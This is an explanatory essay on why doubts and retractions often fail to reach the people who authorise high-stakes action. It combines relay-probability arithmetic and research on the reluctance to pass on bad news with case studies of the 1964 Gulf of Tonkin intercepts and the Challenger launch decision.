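# How Doubts and Retractions Reach the People Who Authorise High-Stakes Action

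## What a doubt or correction must get through to reach the person who decides

In armed forces, intelligence services, space agencies and warning centres, some people gather information and others decide what to do about it. The general who approves an air strike has seldom seen the building, and the manager who approves a launch did not build the rocket. Both work from a file that other people prepared. Sometimes a person lower down or outside the organisation notices an error in the file before the action happens. The study of how such doubts and corrections reach the decision-maker, and why many never do, draws on economics, psychology and the reports of official inquiries.

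In an invented example, an intelligence officer reports on Monday that a riverside warehouse holds rockets. He adds that his only source last saw the building in March. A targeting officer adds the warehouse to the list of possible targets but leaves out the remark about the source because the form has no box for it. By Wednesday the entry has gone up through six officers and into the briefing for the general who must approve the strike. At ten on Thursday morning the intelligence service learns that its source has never been to the town, and it sends out a notice. A captain reads the notice at one o'clock, cannot tell which target it concerns, and asks around. A colleague works it out and tells his major, who saves it for the seven o'clock meeting that evening. The general approves the strike at four, and the bombs fall at six.

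The general is the *authorised decision-maker*, the person or body whose approval the action needs. The *escalation chain* is the series of officers and computer systems through which a matter reaches him. A *target database* is the official record of sites, their functions and their coordinates, which staffs use to draw up strike lists. The remark about one source and an old sighting was a *caveat*, a stated limit on how far anyone can trust a claim. *Contrary evidence* is a wider term that covers any information against the claim on which an action rests, whoever holds it. A *retraction* is a statement by the originator of a claim that it no longer stands. A *fabrication notice* is an intelligence service's warning that a human source invented what he reported. A *recall* is a retraction plus the work of finding every copy and every use of the claim and withdrawing or marking it. In the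 example, nobody recalled the claim after the service retracted it.

The example also lacks three things that might have helped. The captain had no *bypass channel*, a route to senior people that avoids the sender's superiors. Nobody below the general had *stop authority*, the power to halt an action until someone has settled a doubt. And the service received no *acknowledgement*, a named recipient's confirmation that he has received and understood the message, so at noon it could not know that its notice was unread.

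### Five conditions

A doubt can change the decision only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone voices it.
2. Each relay in the chain passes it on.
3. It reaches a person with stop authority, and does not end with an adviser who merely finds it interesting.
4. It arrives in time, which means before the last moment at which anyone can still call the action off.
5. The recipient can tie it to the claim it corrects.

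A correct doubt faces the same obstacles as a mistaken one, because none of the conditions depends on whether the doubt is right. If any of the first four is not met, the general hears nothing, so he cannot tell which condition failed.

The fifth condition is easy to overlook. A notice that source 417 is unreliable means little to a reader whose file never mentioned source 417. The remedy can be simple. *Filtering and Trust as Tools for the Operational Commander* (Davis, 2006) describes a headquarters that showed its own units, tracked almost live, on one display and the enemy's units, known from older reports, on another, so the commander could not look at the enemy's positions without remembering that they were out of date.

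### The arithmetic of relays

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, argued in 1965 that errors multiply as people pass a message along a chain, which he called "whispering down the lane". Haeffele and Hobson recount in *Inside Leviathan* that he thought error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also grows with the complexity of the message. Anthony Downs, a consultant to the RAND Corporation, had reached a similar view in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964). He assumed that officials serve their own interests at least part of the time, and concluded that they inevitably distort what they send upwards. Under many common conditions, he argued, these distortions accumulate with each level instead of cancelling out, so the people at the top receive a picture that is too optimistic and too close to their own preconceptions. He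 developed the theory at book length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

Tullock's noise and Downs's self-interest are different causes, and the difference matters later. Noise damages every message alike, while self-interest damages the unwelcome ones.

Oliver Williamson set out the multiplication most explicitly in a 1967 model, which *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) revisits. He took the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out and multiplied it level by level. If 90% of an instruction survives the first step and 95% of that survives the next, 85.5% arrives. Williamson drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story or a picture along a line. In one, eighteen people redrew an owl in turn, each copying the previous drawing, and the last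 drawing was recognisably a cat. Bartlett reported that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and that participants tended to believe they had dropped only inessential details. Caveats are vulnerable to the same losses because they consist largely of names, numbers and details that seem inessential.

Likewise, if each of *n* relays independently passes on a doubt with probability *r*, the doubt arrives with probability *r*ⁿ.

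| Chance that each relay passes it on | 3 relays | 6 relays | 10 relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

So six fairly conscientious officers in a chain, each forwarding four doubts out of five, together stop about three quarters of them. Tullock's word "exponentially" is a little loose here. The chance that a doubt survives shrinks exponentially, but the chance that it is lost rises steeply at first and then flattens. At 0.8 per relay, the first officer adds twenty percentage points to the chance of loss and the sixth adds fewer than seven. Removing one officer from a chain of six therefore raises the chance of survival only from 0.26 to 0.33, whereas raising every officer's forwarding rate from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. Relaying is also just one of the five conditions, and if the other four each hold with probability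 0.8 as well, a doubt has about one chance in nine of meeting all five.

Six relays is a plausible number. The Volcker Alliance's *People on People on People* reports seventeen layers of appointees in US cabinet departments when John F. Kennedy took office in 1961 and seventy-one in 2017, though an ordinary message would not pass through all of them.

Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that monitoring could hold errors in check, and that errors add up along the chain rather than multiply. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no copy can be more faithful than its original, and each relay's error rate applies only to whatever is still correct when it arrives. They seem plainly right about a doubt that an officer has dropped, since the next officer cannot forward what he never got. They are less clearly right about a doubt that an officer has garbled, because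 a reader who finds a figure odd can telephone the author, and then the message improves on its way up. The formula for compounding errors assumes that nobody asks back. As an Econlib article on expert advice points out, asking back is harder in a bureaucracy than in a doctor's surgery, because the person who uses the opinion does not deal directly with the person who formed it.

A low *r* is not always a fault. Davis treats filtering as a skill that commanders and their staffs need, because too much information slows decisions. Econlib describes the same trade-off, in which a larger organisation gathers more information but transmits it less reliably. An officer may follow his instructions exactly and still drop an important doubt along with nine trivial ones.

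### A second route, and why it helps less than it should

Downs thought that senior officials need redundant channels, and ways to bypass the intermediate levels, to check how much the official channel distorts, even though these look inefficient. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a bypass channel delivers a doubt with probability 0.5, independently of the main chain. Both routes fail with probability 0.74 × 0.5, or 0.37, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.63, more than double the 0.26 for the main chain alone.

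The bypass route may not be independent of the main chain. Both may end at the same staff officer, or the person who receives the bypass message may ask the main chain for its opinion and accept the answer. Two recipients may also each assume the other is handling the matter, and dual alerts have in practice reduced follow-up. The most damaging dependence probably follows from Downs's own premise that people block what their superiors do not want to hear, because the same doubts are then blocked on both routes.

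In a made-up example, half of all doubts are routine and half are unwelcome. A routine doubt has a 0.50 probability of getting up the main chain and a 0.95 probability of getting through the bypass. For an unwelcome doubt, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05. An auditor would find averages of 0.26 for the chain and 0.5 for the bypass. If the auditor treated the routes as independent, these averages would give a 0.63 chance that at least one delivers a doubt. The actual chance is 0.52, because both routes tend to fail on the same doubts. The bypass mainly helps routine doubts, which needed it less, and an unwelcome doubt has only a 0.07 chance of getting through by either route.

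### Why a retraction is harder than a doubt

A doubt has to reach only one person with the power to stop the action, but to remove an error, a retraction has to reach every place where someone has stored or used the claim. Suppose staff have copied a claim into ten documents and databases, and each copy is independently corrected with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten are corrected is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and on average one stale copy remains. For a 0.9 chance of correcting all ten, the probability for each copy would have to be about 0.99.

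The general doesn't need a complete recall, since his decision rests on one file, and that file has a nine-in-ten chance of being corrected. But the originator seldom knows which of the ten copies will reach the general. An analyst who finds the claim in an uncorrected summary may also put it back into a corrected file, or may count three copies as three sources.

Dependence makes redundant routes less useful, but it helps here. If all ten documents draw the claim from a single record, one correction fixes them all and the chance goes back up to 0.9. If ten people typed the claim in by hand, each copy has to be corrected separately. The calculation above also holds only if somebody knows that the copies exist.

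### Reluctance to pass on bad news

The 0.8 in these sums is only an illustration. Psychologists have measured a related rate, how often people pass on news that the recipient will not like. In 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on such news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the original experiment. While each of 36 subjects was busy with a dummy task, a second experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was absent, should call home for good news or for bad news. Both experimenters then left, supposedly to look for him. Soon afterwards he walked in; he was in fact their accomplice. Of the 36 subjects, 35 told him that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him so. When it was bad, 26% did,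 even though he asked whether they knew anything more about the call. The sample is small and the percentages are rough, but most subjects with bad news mentioned the message without saying that the news was bad. The equivalent in a headquarters would be an officer who knows exactly what the issue with a target is but writes only that "there may be an issue".

Two years later Tesser, Rosen and Mary Conlee varied who came back into the room. When the news concerned the person returning, every subject passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When a bystander returned instead, 85% told him about the call and whether the news was good or bad. Head and colleagues take this to mean that people are reluctant only when facing the person affected. If the same holds in organisations, people would probably share doubts freely with colleagues but not with the superior whose plan those doubts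 would upset.

Later work has mostly reproduced the effect, though it is unclear when it is strong. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) found it among both friends and strangers in an experiment with 165 pairs of women. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned fewer of the cards that carried bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid, so importance seems to have made silence more likely. By contrast, *Spoiling the party* (Mol, Soraperra and van der Weele, 2024) found in an online experiment with 1,512 participants that people passed on more inconvenient information when the harm at stake was large.

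These results may not conflict. The postcards carried news that was bad for the recipient, while in Mol and colleagues' game the sender could, at a small cost, warn the receiver that a profitable action would hurt others. A doubt about a strike is more like the warning in the game than the news on the postcards, which is mildly encouraging.

The right remedy also depends on why people hold back bad news. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark and that the friend now asked about it. Among the 309 students he analysed, reluctance to tell averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did. Dibble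 notes that students could hardly expect blame for an exam the friend sat, and that imagined behaviour may not match real behaviour. A captain who questions a general's target has more reason to worry about himself, and that worry has some basis. ZME Science reported on eleven experiments by Harvard psychologists, who found that people like the bearers of bad news less even when the bearers are plainly innocent.

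### Corrections that arrive and still do not take

Even a correction that reaches the right person on time must overcome what that person already believes. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. The readers first learned that a closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction that the closet had been empty. They then answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions. Many who could recall the correction still blamed the paint and gas for the fire. Readers relied less on that explanation when the experimenters replaced it with another, evidence of arson.

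Estimates of how much misinformation persists after correction differ widely. Chan, Jones, Hall Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found a large effect, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation of 0.05, barely distinguishable from zero. The two teams selected different studies, and neither average is firm enough to rely on.

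Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were weaker when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had encountered it repeatedly, and when time had passed before the correction. A claim in a target file can easily meet all three conditions. They also found that corrections were stronger when they came from the source of the error, which is a reason to have the originator retract the claim in its own name.

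### From the laboratory to the chain of command

Most of these subjects were students or volunteers with no duty to speak and no career to lose. A duty to speak might make people more likely to pass on bad news, while a risk to their careers might make them less likely to. In an experiment by Head and colleagues, 35 undergraduates played middle managers who were told to pass budget decisions to their subordinates. They did so, and for bad news they chose a face-to-face meeting more often than a telephone call or a memo, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. An explicit duty to relay news may therefore remove much of the silence that Rosen and Tesser saw. But the news in that experiment went down from manager to subordinate, and the managers were relaying somebody else's decision.

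A serving officer passing a doubt upwards faces pressures that no student does. *Loyalty and Dissent* (Barno and Bensahel, 2019) lists several for newly promoted American generals and admirals. Older colleagues tell them to be team players and stay in their lane, superiors may take private disagreement for disloyalty, and a small circle of the most senior officers largely decides who reaches the top ranks. Experiments can show that people withhold unwelcome news and keep using retracted claims, and what makes both worse, but they cannot establish the value of *r* for a particular headquarters, where rank, duty and the prospect of deaths all affect the same officer at once. To avoid relying on the chain alone, Barno and Bensahel proposed confidential dissent channels across the US military, which unlike the State Department had none, and a separate channel for generals and admirals.

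## The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964: a commander's doubt and a one-sided file

Dissent channels exist for doubts that would otherwise not reach senior decision-makers. On 4 August 1964, a naval captain off the coast of North Vietnam questioned his own reports of an enemy attack. His doubt did reach the US Secretary of Defense before the order to retaliate went out, but the order was still sent.

The captain, John Herrick, was leading a Desoto patrol, the Navy's name for a destroyer's voyage along an Asian coast with a van of radio-interception equipment lashed to its deck. In the same weeks South Vietnamese commandos, working to an American plan, were shelling islands and radar stations on that coast. Separate officers ran the patrols and the raids, but the North Vietnamese connected the two. On the afternoon of 2 August three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked Herrick's ship, the *Maddox*.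 American listening stations had warned him, the only damage was a single bullet hole, and President Lyndon Johnson decided not to strike back. A second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, joined the patrol. On the night of 4 August, in poor weather, the two ships spent about two hours manoeuvring and firing at radar contacts that appeared, vanished and reappeared elsewhere. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, concluded in his 2001 study *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that nobody attacked the ships that night. North Vietnam's navy was busy salvaging two of the boats damaged on 2 August.

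### 4 August in Washington time

Most of the times below come from the *Chronology of Events* (1964), which the Department of Defense produced within the month from cables, recordings and talks with the officials involved. The times of the intercepts and the shooting come from Hanyok, converted from Greenwich time, and the time of Herrick's 2:48 message comes from the U.S. Naval Institute. Ships and headquarters used different clocks, and the two main sources differ by up to an hour on when the battle began.

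| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:15 am | US Marines at a listening station in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, warn of a possible attack on the patrol. |
| 9:12 am | Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, tells Johnson of the warning. |
| 9:25 am | McNamara and senior officers begin to discuss retaliation and examine target folders. |
| 10:40 am | The destroyers open fire. |
| 12:35 pm | The shooting is over. Herrick reports two enemy boats sunk. |
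| 1:04–2:50 pm | Over lunch with McNamara and others, Johnson agrees to a swift retaliatory strike. |
| 1:27 pm | Herrick sends a message doubting many of the contacts and asking for a complete evaluation. |
| 1:59 pm | Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the Pacific commander in Honolulu, telephones the substance to General David Burchinal at the Pentagon. |
| 2:08 pm | Sharp tells Burchinal that a torpedo attack certainly happened, though many of the reported torpedoes may be sonar errors. |
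| 2:48 pm | Herrick reports that he is certain the original ambush was genuine, but that the rest is confusing. |
| 3:06 pm | McNamara tells the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Johnson wants the strikes at 7 pm. |
| 3:33 pm | The NSA issues a translation that looks like a North Vietnamese report on the battle. |
| 4:08 pm | McNamara asks Sharp whether there might have been no attack. Sharp sees a "slight possibility" and advises holding the order to execute until they have a definite indication. |
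| 4:40 pm | Sharp tells Burchinal that it may be as well to wait an hour or so to be certain. |
| 4:47 pm | McNamara, his deputy and the Joint Chiefs meet to go through the evidence. |
| 4:49 pm | The Pentagon transmits the strike order. |
| 5:23 pm | Sharp calls to say that an intercepted message has removed his doubts. |
| 6:15–6:38 pm | The National Security Council meets, and Johnson approves the plan. |
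| 7:30 pm | The carrier *Constellation* receives the order with an instruction to hold. The release follows at 7:50. |
| 10:43 pm | The carrier *Ticonderoga* launches the first four strike aircraft. |
| 11:36 pm | Johnson goes on radio and television to announce the strikes. |
| 1:15 am | The first aircraft hit their target. |

### A doubt that arrived

Herrick wrote, "Review of action makes many reported contacts and torpedoes fired appear doubtful." He blamed freak weather effects on the radar and overeager sonar operators, and noted that nobody on the *Maddox* had seen a boat. He wanted a complete evaluation before anyone took further action.

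This doubt met all five conditions for changing a decision. Herrick voiced it, Sharp relayed it, and it reached a man who could hold back the order, with hours to spare and no confusion about which claim it concerned. According to the Department of Defense, Sharp's telephone call reached the Pentagon's command centre after 32 minutes, while the written message took an hour and a half to two hours. (In the U.S. Naval Institute's account, the written message arrived at once, which seems to be a mistake.) Sharp complained that people had overloaded the circuit by marking so many messages "Flash", the highest priority, and told them to stop.

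Herrick's doubt did shrink on its way to McNamara. Herrick had asked for a complete evaluation. By 4:08 the question was whether any attack had taken place, and Sharp proposed to settle it with a definite report from a subordinate admiral within the hour. Herrick had also weakened his own case. In one message he wrote that the action left many doubts except for an apparent ambush at the beginning, and at 2:48 he called that ambush certain. So McNamara was hearing that most of the torpedoes were imaginary but the first was probably real, and one real torpedo was enough for someone deciding whether to retaliate.

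McNamara asked Sharp directly whether the attack had happened, then worked out how much time they had. The strike was due at seven, and even if confirmation took another two hours, there would still be an hour to issue the order. The pilots could prepare in the meantime. This plan was reasonable for a real deadline, but seven o'clock mostly wasn't one. The Joint Chiefs had told McNamara's deputy at 12:20 that the hour made no military difference, except that fewer people would be at the bases at first light. McNamara told Sharp he was in a hurry because he did not want to announce the attack without announcing the response, or announce the response before it happened. The carriers could not launch at seven anyway, partly because their clocks were set to a different time from Saigon's and partly because they were not in position. Sharp could have had more than six hours for his evaluation.

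### Five items of evidence and how many sources

In the Department of Defense's own words, the 4:47 meeting gathered evidence "to overcome lack of a clear and convincing showing" that an attack had occurred. The order left two minutes after the meeting began, though officials could still have recalled it. They settled on five points:

1. Someone had illuminated the *Turner Joy* while firing on it with automatic weapons.
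2. One of the destroyers had seen cockpit lights.
3. A North Vietnamese patrol boat had shot at two American aircraft, according to an intercept.
4. North Vietnam had announced that two of its boats were "sacrificed", also according to an intercept.
5. Admiral Sharp had determined that there was an attack.

The third and fourth points came from the same NSA translation. The fifth also relied on it in part, since Sharp cited the "sacrificed" message when he called at 5:23, along with further reports from the *Turner Joy*. If five independent items each had an even chance of being wrong, all five would be wrong one time in 32. With only three independent sources, the figure would be one in eight. Even that is too low, because the sources were not fully independent. The crews who reported lights had been on alert for an attack since the warning from Phu Bai. The list also omits the *Ticonderoga*'s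 earlier report that its pilots saw no vessels or wakes apart from the two destroyers.

The intercepts were so influential because they seemed to be independent evidence of a battle. Weather that could mislead a radar operator could not make a North Vietnamese officer report one. The intercepts also had a good record. An internal NSA history describes the warning before the real attack of 2 August as impeccable, and adds that Herrick came to rely on such intelligence "almost implicitly".

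### How the proof came about

In Hanyok's reconstruction, the morning's warning was the Marines' interpretation of a message about readying three boats for "military operations". They had caught only the first part, and it named no target. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or, at sea, a voyage. Navy listeners at San Miguel in the Philippines translated the same message as an order about refuelling. They gave their version a lower priority, so it did not go out until 2:38 pm, two hours after the shooting had stopped.

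Phu Bai had by then undercut its own warning. At about 10:40 am, just as the destroyers opened fire, it reported that a tug was towing one of the three boats, along with another damaged one, and that the boat would not take part in any operation. This was close to a retraction from the originator, six hours before the strike order. The NSA did not tell recipients to disregard the warning. In a report at 9:30 pm, more than an hour before the first launch, it acknowledged that the boats named in the warning seemed not to have been involved, and suggested that others had come from a base at Quang Khe. The boats at Quang Khe carried no torpedoes and could not have covered the distance in time. The analysts accepted the correction but kept their conclusion, as many readers did in Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's experiment.

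The afternoon's translation had worse problems. Shortly before noon, San Miguel had picked up two messages a few minutes apart. In the first, the North Vietnamese claimed to have fired on two planes and said they had sacrificed "two comrades", which fits their claims and casualties from 2 August. The second described aircraft falling into the sea, and probably came from observers on the coast or in boats nearby who had seen American flares. The NSA combined the messages into one translation, in which "two comrades" became "two ships". On 8 August San Miguel sent in a version of the second message with its own North Vietnamese serial number, which shows that the two messages were separate.

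The timing alone should have raised suspicion. A North Vietnamese radio operator had logged the supposed after-action report at 11:42 am Washington time, nearly an hour before the destroyers stopped shooting. But the NSA issued its translation at 3:33 pm without pointing this out, and readers in Washington took it for a report on a finished battle.

Fewer than ten people staffed the NSA's crisis cell, working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and some of the linguists were only a year or two out of language school. They were unsure whether the message referred to that night or to 2 August. They chose that night because the message was intercepted during the battle, a decision Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss". McNamara could not tell from the translation that they had been unsure.

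### The file after the strike

The most often quoted figures from Hanyok's study concern which intelligence reports were used. The official version of the attack rested on fifteen reports, but he found 122 relevant ones. The NSA's summaries after the incident and its October 1964 chronology left out nearly 90 percent of the relevant material. For the supposed attack itself, the chronology used six of 59 reports.

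Most of this selection came too late to explain the decision of 4 August. The summaries began that night, and the NSA did not ask its stations for everything they had until after the strike. On the afternoon of 4 August, a mistaken warning and a mistaken translation were enough to outweigh Herrick's doubt. The selection kept it outweighed afterwards by leaving out evidence that supported it. The six reports in the chronology could all pass for signs of aggression. The other 53 included the reports of towing and evidence that the North Vietnamese did not know where the destroyers were. The chronology also did not address the silence on the night of 4 August, when American listeners heard no attack orders or relayed target positions, though they had heard many on 2 August.

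The summaries contained fragments that looked like confirmation. One quoted "Khoai had met the enemy". The original message, sent hours after the shooting, was an instruction about what a boat must do *when* it met the enemy. The summaries gave no source numbers, so readers could not check the quotation against the original.

A selective file can outweigh a doubt that nobody has rebutted or hidden. Herrick's message stayed on record, but anyone who compared it with six reports pointing the other way would think him overcautious. On 7 August, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorised Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia. The NSA drew on the same chronology for the material it gave Senate committees when they investigated in 1968 and 1975. Many senators still remained sceptical in 1968, which suggests that the one-sided file was not very persuasive.

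### Error, loyalty or deceit

Hanyok says the intercepts were mishandled, but not as part of a conspiracy. The people involved believed the attack had happened, wanted to support the Navy's account, and explained away what did not fit. But he also judges that the summaries were "deliberately skewed". These statements can both be true, since someone can sincerely believe a conclusion and still choose the evidence for it dishonestly. The press report in History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* described the intercepts as falsified, and the U.S. Naval Institute attributes that finding to him. According to his study, however, the fragments were genuine, and the NSA had taken them out of context.

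He also rejects the claim that the administration pressed the NSA for the answer it wanted, mainly because the participants denied it, which is rather thin support. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled that officials wanted the intercepts fast, without time for analysis, and that he and his colleagues were told to give the facts without discussing how good the evidence was. Cline could not speak for the NSA's analysts, but his account shows how officials can miss a caveat even if nobody alters a document.

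Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, replied to Hanyok's study in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), subtitled "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling" (SIGINT is signals intelligence). He found its case against a second attack even more convincing than earlier ones, but disagreed with other parts of the study. Hanyok (2006) answered him in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*. The dispute looks different depending on the date. Honest error explains most of what happened on the afternoon of 4 August, when the intercepts that senior officials saw did point to an attack. It explains much less by October, because the analysts had by then had two months to read the rest.

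The Navy's official history, by Edward Marolda and Oscar Fitzgerald (1986), treated the evidence for the second attack as conclusive. Hanyok objects that it linked parts of two unrelated intercepts and left out a commando raid under way that night. If he is right, the Navy was still repeating the mistaken link 22 years later. His own correction stayed classified until 2005. History News Network cites a *New York Times* report that senior NSA officials feared comparisons with the intelligence used to justify the Iraq war, which relied partly on the discredited informant known as Curveball.

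The harshest reading comes from the U.S. Naval Institute, which accuses McNamara of deliberately distorting the evidence and misleading Congress. Its best evidence is that he told Johnson privately that the commando raids had a bearing on the attack of 2 August, then told senators that the Navy was not aware of any such actions. This is strong evidence that he misled Congress about provocation, but it does not show that he disbelieved the reports of 4 August. His questions to Sharp suggest that he wanted to be sure, although he did not intend to miss the schedule.

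What Johnson knew is less clear. He wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him "two comrades" might mean two boats or two men, so at least one ambiguity reached him, and Hanyok says that Johnson demanded verification because of the doubts. The Department of Defense records that McNamara outlined the plan at the evening meeting and everyone approved it. Its account does not mention Herrick's message or Sharp's advice to hold the order. The Pentagon compiled that account partly from talks with McNamara, and the omission proves little about whether Johnson knew of either. A few days later Johnson remarked that the sailors had only been shooting at flying fish.

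### Whether waiting would have helped

Six weeks later, on 18 September, two other destroyers on a Desoto patrol fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts, and their crews claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. The military began planning another reprisal, but the Joint Chiefs ordered a search for debris the next morning. The searchers found nothing, not even an oil slick, and Johnson ordered no strike. In August Herrick had suggested the same kind of search, and there was daylight for it before the first strike aircraft took off at 9:43 a.m. by the carriers' clocks. The comparison is rough, because by September Johnson had already hit North Vietnam once and had his resolution, so he had less reason to act.

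There is also evidence that an evaluation would have reached the wrong conclusion. Navy teams reviewed the incident within weeks, a Defense Department team interviewed the crews and pilots in mid-August, and all the teams confirmed the attack. A quicker review on 4 August would have relied on the same witnesses and translation, and Herrick's second look had already made him more certain of the ambush.

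Comparing the intercepts with one another would have been a better check. Phu Bai's towing report was available from the morning, San Miguel's "two comrades" from 12:46 pm and its refuelling report from 2:38 pm, all before the strike order. An analyst who compared all three could have seen that the boats in the warning were not attacking anyone and that the two sunken "ships" were doubtful. Herrick could hardly have asked for this comparison, because he did not know that the warning was an interpretation.

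Even then, Johnson might have gone ahead. He had agreed at lunch to retaliate, before the translation existed, and he was running for election against Barry Goldwater, who would have gained from any hesitation. Waiting a few hours for the Navy would probably only have delayed the strike, but checking the intercepts might have stopped it if Johnson was still willing to call it off.

Congress had more time, and better evidence already existed when it voted. On 6 August, American listeners intercepted a North Vietnamese naval summary of the recent fighting. It covered 2 and 5 August but listed nothing for the 4th. According to Hanyok, no evaluation of the incident had ever used the summary.

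## Challenger and Columbia: engineers' objections that stopped below the top managers

Herrick's doubt about the Tonkin attack reached the Secretary of Defense, but a written recommendation against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* did not reach the officials with the final say. Engineers at a rocket manufacturer made the recommendation to NASA, the US space agency, on the evening of 27 January 1986, because of the forecast cold. *Challenger* launched the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the evening from the testimony of the people who discussed the launch by telephone.

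### Four levels and a silent file

A shuttle launch needed approval at four levels, of which Level I was the highest.

| Level | Role | For *Challenger* |
|---|---|---|
| I | Associate Administrator for Space Flight, NASA headquarters | Jesse Moore |
| II | Shuttle programme manager, Johnson Space Center, Houston | Arnold Aldrich |
| III | Project managers at the NASA centres | Lawrence Mulloy (boosters) and his superior Stanley Reinartz, both of Marshall Space Flight Center, Alabama |
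| IV | Contractors, who certify their own parts in writing | Joseph Kilminster of Morton Thiokol, maker of the booster motors |

William Lucas, the director of Marshall, was outside this chain, although Reinartz and Mulloy kept him informed.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. Since December 1982 NASA had listed the seal as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after hot gas had eroded a ring in another joint, Mulloy put a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the readiness papers for *Challenger*, several inches thick, did not mention the O-rings.

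### The evening of 27 January

Marshall's rocket motor manager first raised the issue at about one in the afternoon, by asking a Thiokol colleague whether the company had any concerns about the cold. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C), and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah met within hours and were alarmed.

At 5:45 pm they joined a first conference call with Marshall. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, understood them to want a delay, and afterwards rang Reinartz to suggest that he warn Aldrich. Reinartz, who had heard only "questions and issues", did not warn him. He later confirmed to a commissioner that he was the person who had decided not to take the matter to Level II. His decision alone stopped the doubt, whereas in a long chain a doubt weakens a little at each relay.

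The main call began at 8:45 pm. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold makes the rubber stiffer, so a ring might move into place too slowly to stop the hot gas. After the coldest flight, in January 1985, he had seen jet-black grease where gas had blown past a ring. Somebody objected that a flight at 75°F had also left soot. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left far more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when the others asked him to. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F, and Kilminster backed him.

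Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Hardy's remark shows that Thiokol could still stop the launch. If Thiokol had repeated its recommendation, Marshall would probably have called off the launch, and it would hardly have mattered that Aldrich knew nothing of the dispute.

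Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted thirty. In Utah, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw that the managers were not listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

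Lund later said that NASA had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly. That evening the company found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved this, since five of the joints held even on the fatal flight.

At eleven Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued for a delay during the break and now did so again. He was told that it was not his concern and that the NASA managers would pass on his points "in advisory capacity".

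Around 11:30 pm Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich. They told him that the ships sent to recover the boosters were in heavy seas and might lose the parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-rings were a Level III matter, which Level III had resolved without breaking any launch rule.

### What the officials said they would have done

Moore, Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy Space Center all told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that with that information they would not have launched below 53°F. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

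Officials testifying after seven deaths had a strong motive to say so, and Lucas's own testimony casts some doubt on the claim. He admitted hearing at five that morning that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F, but said the fax with Kilminster's signature had reassured him.

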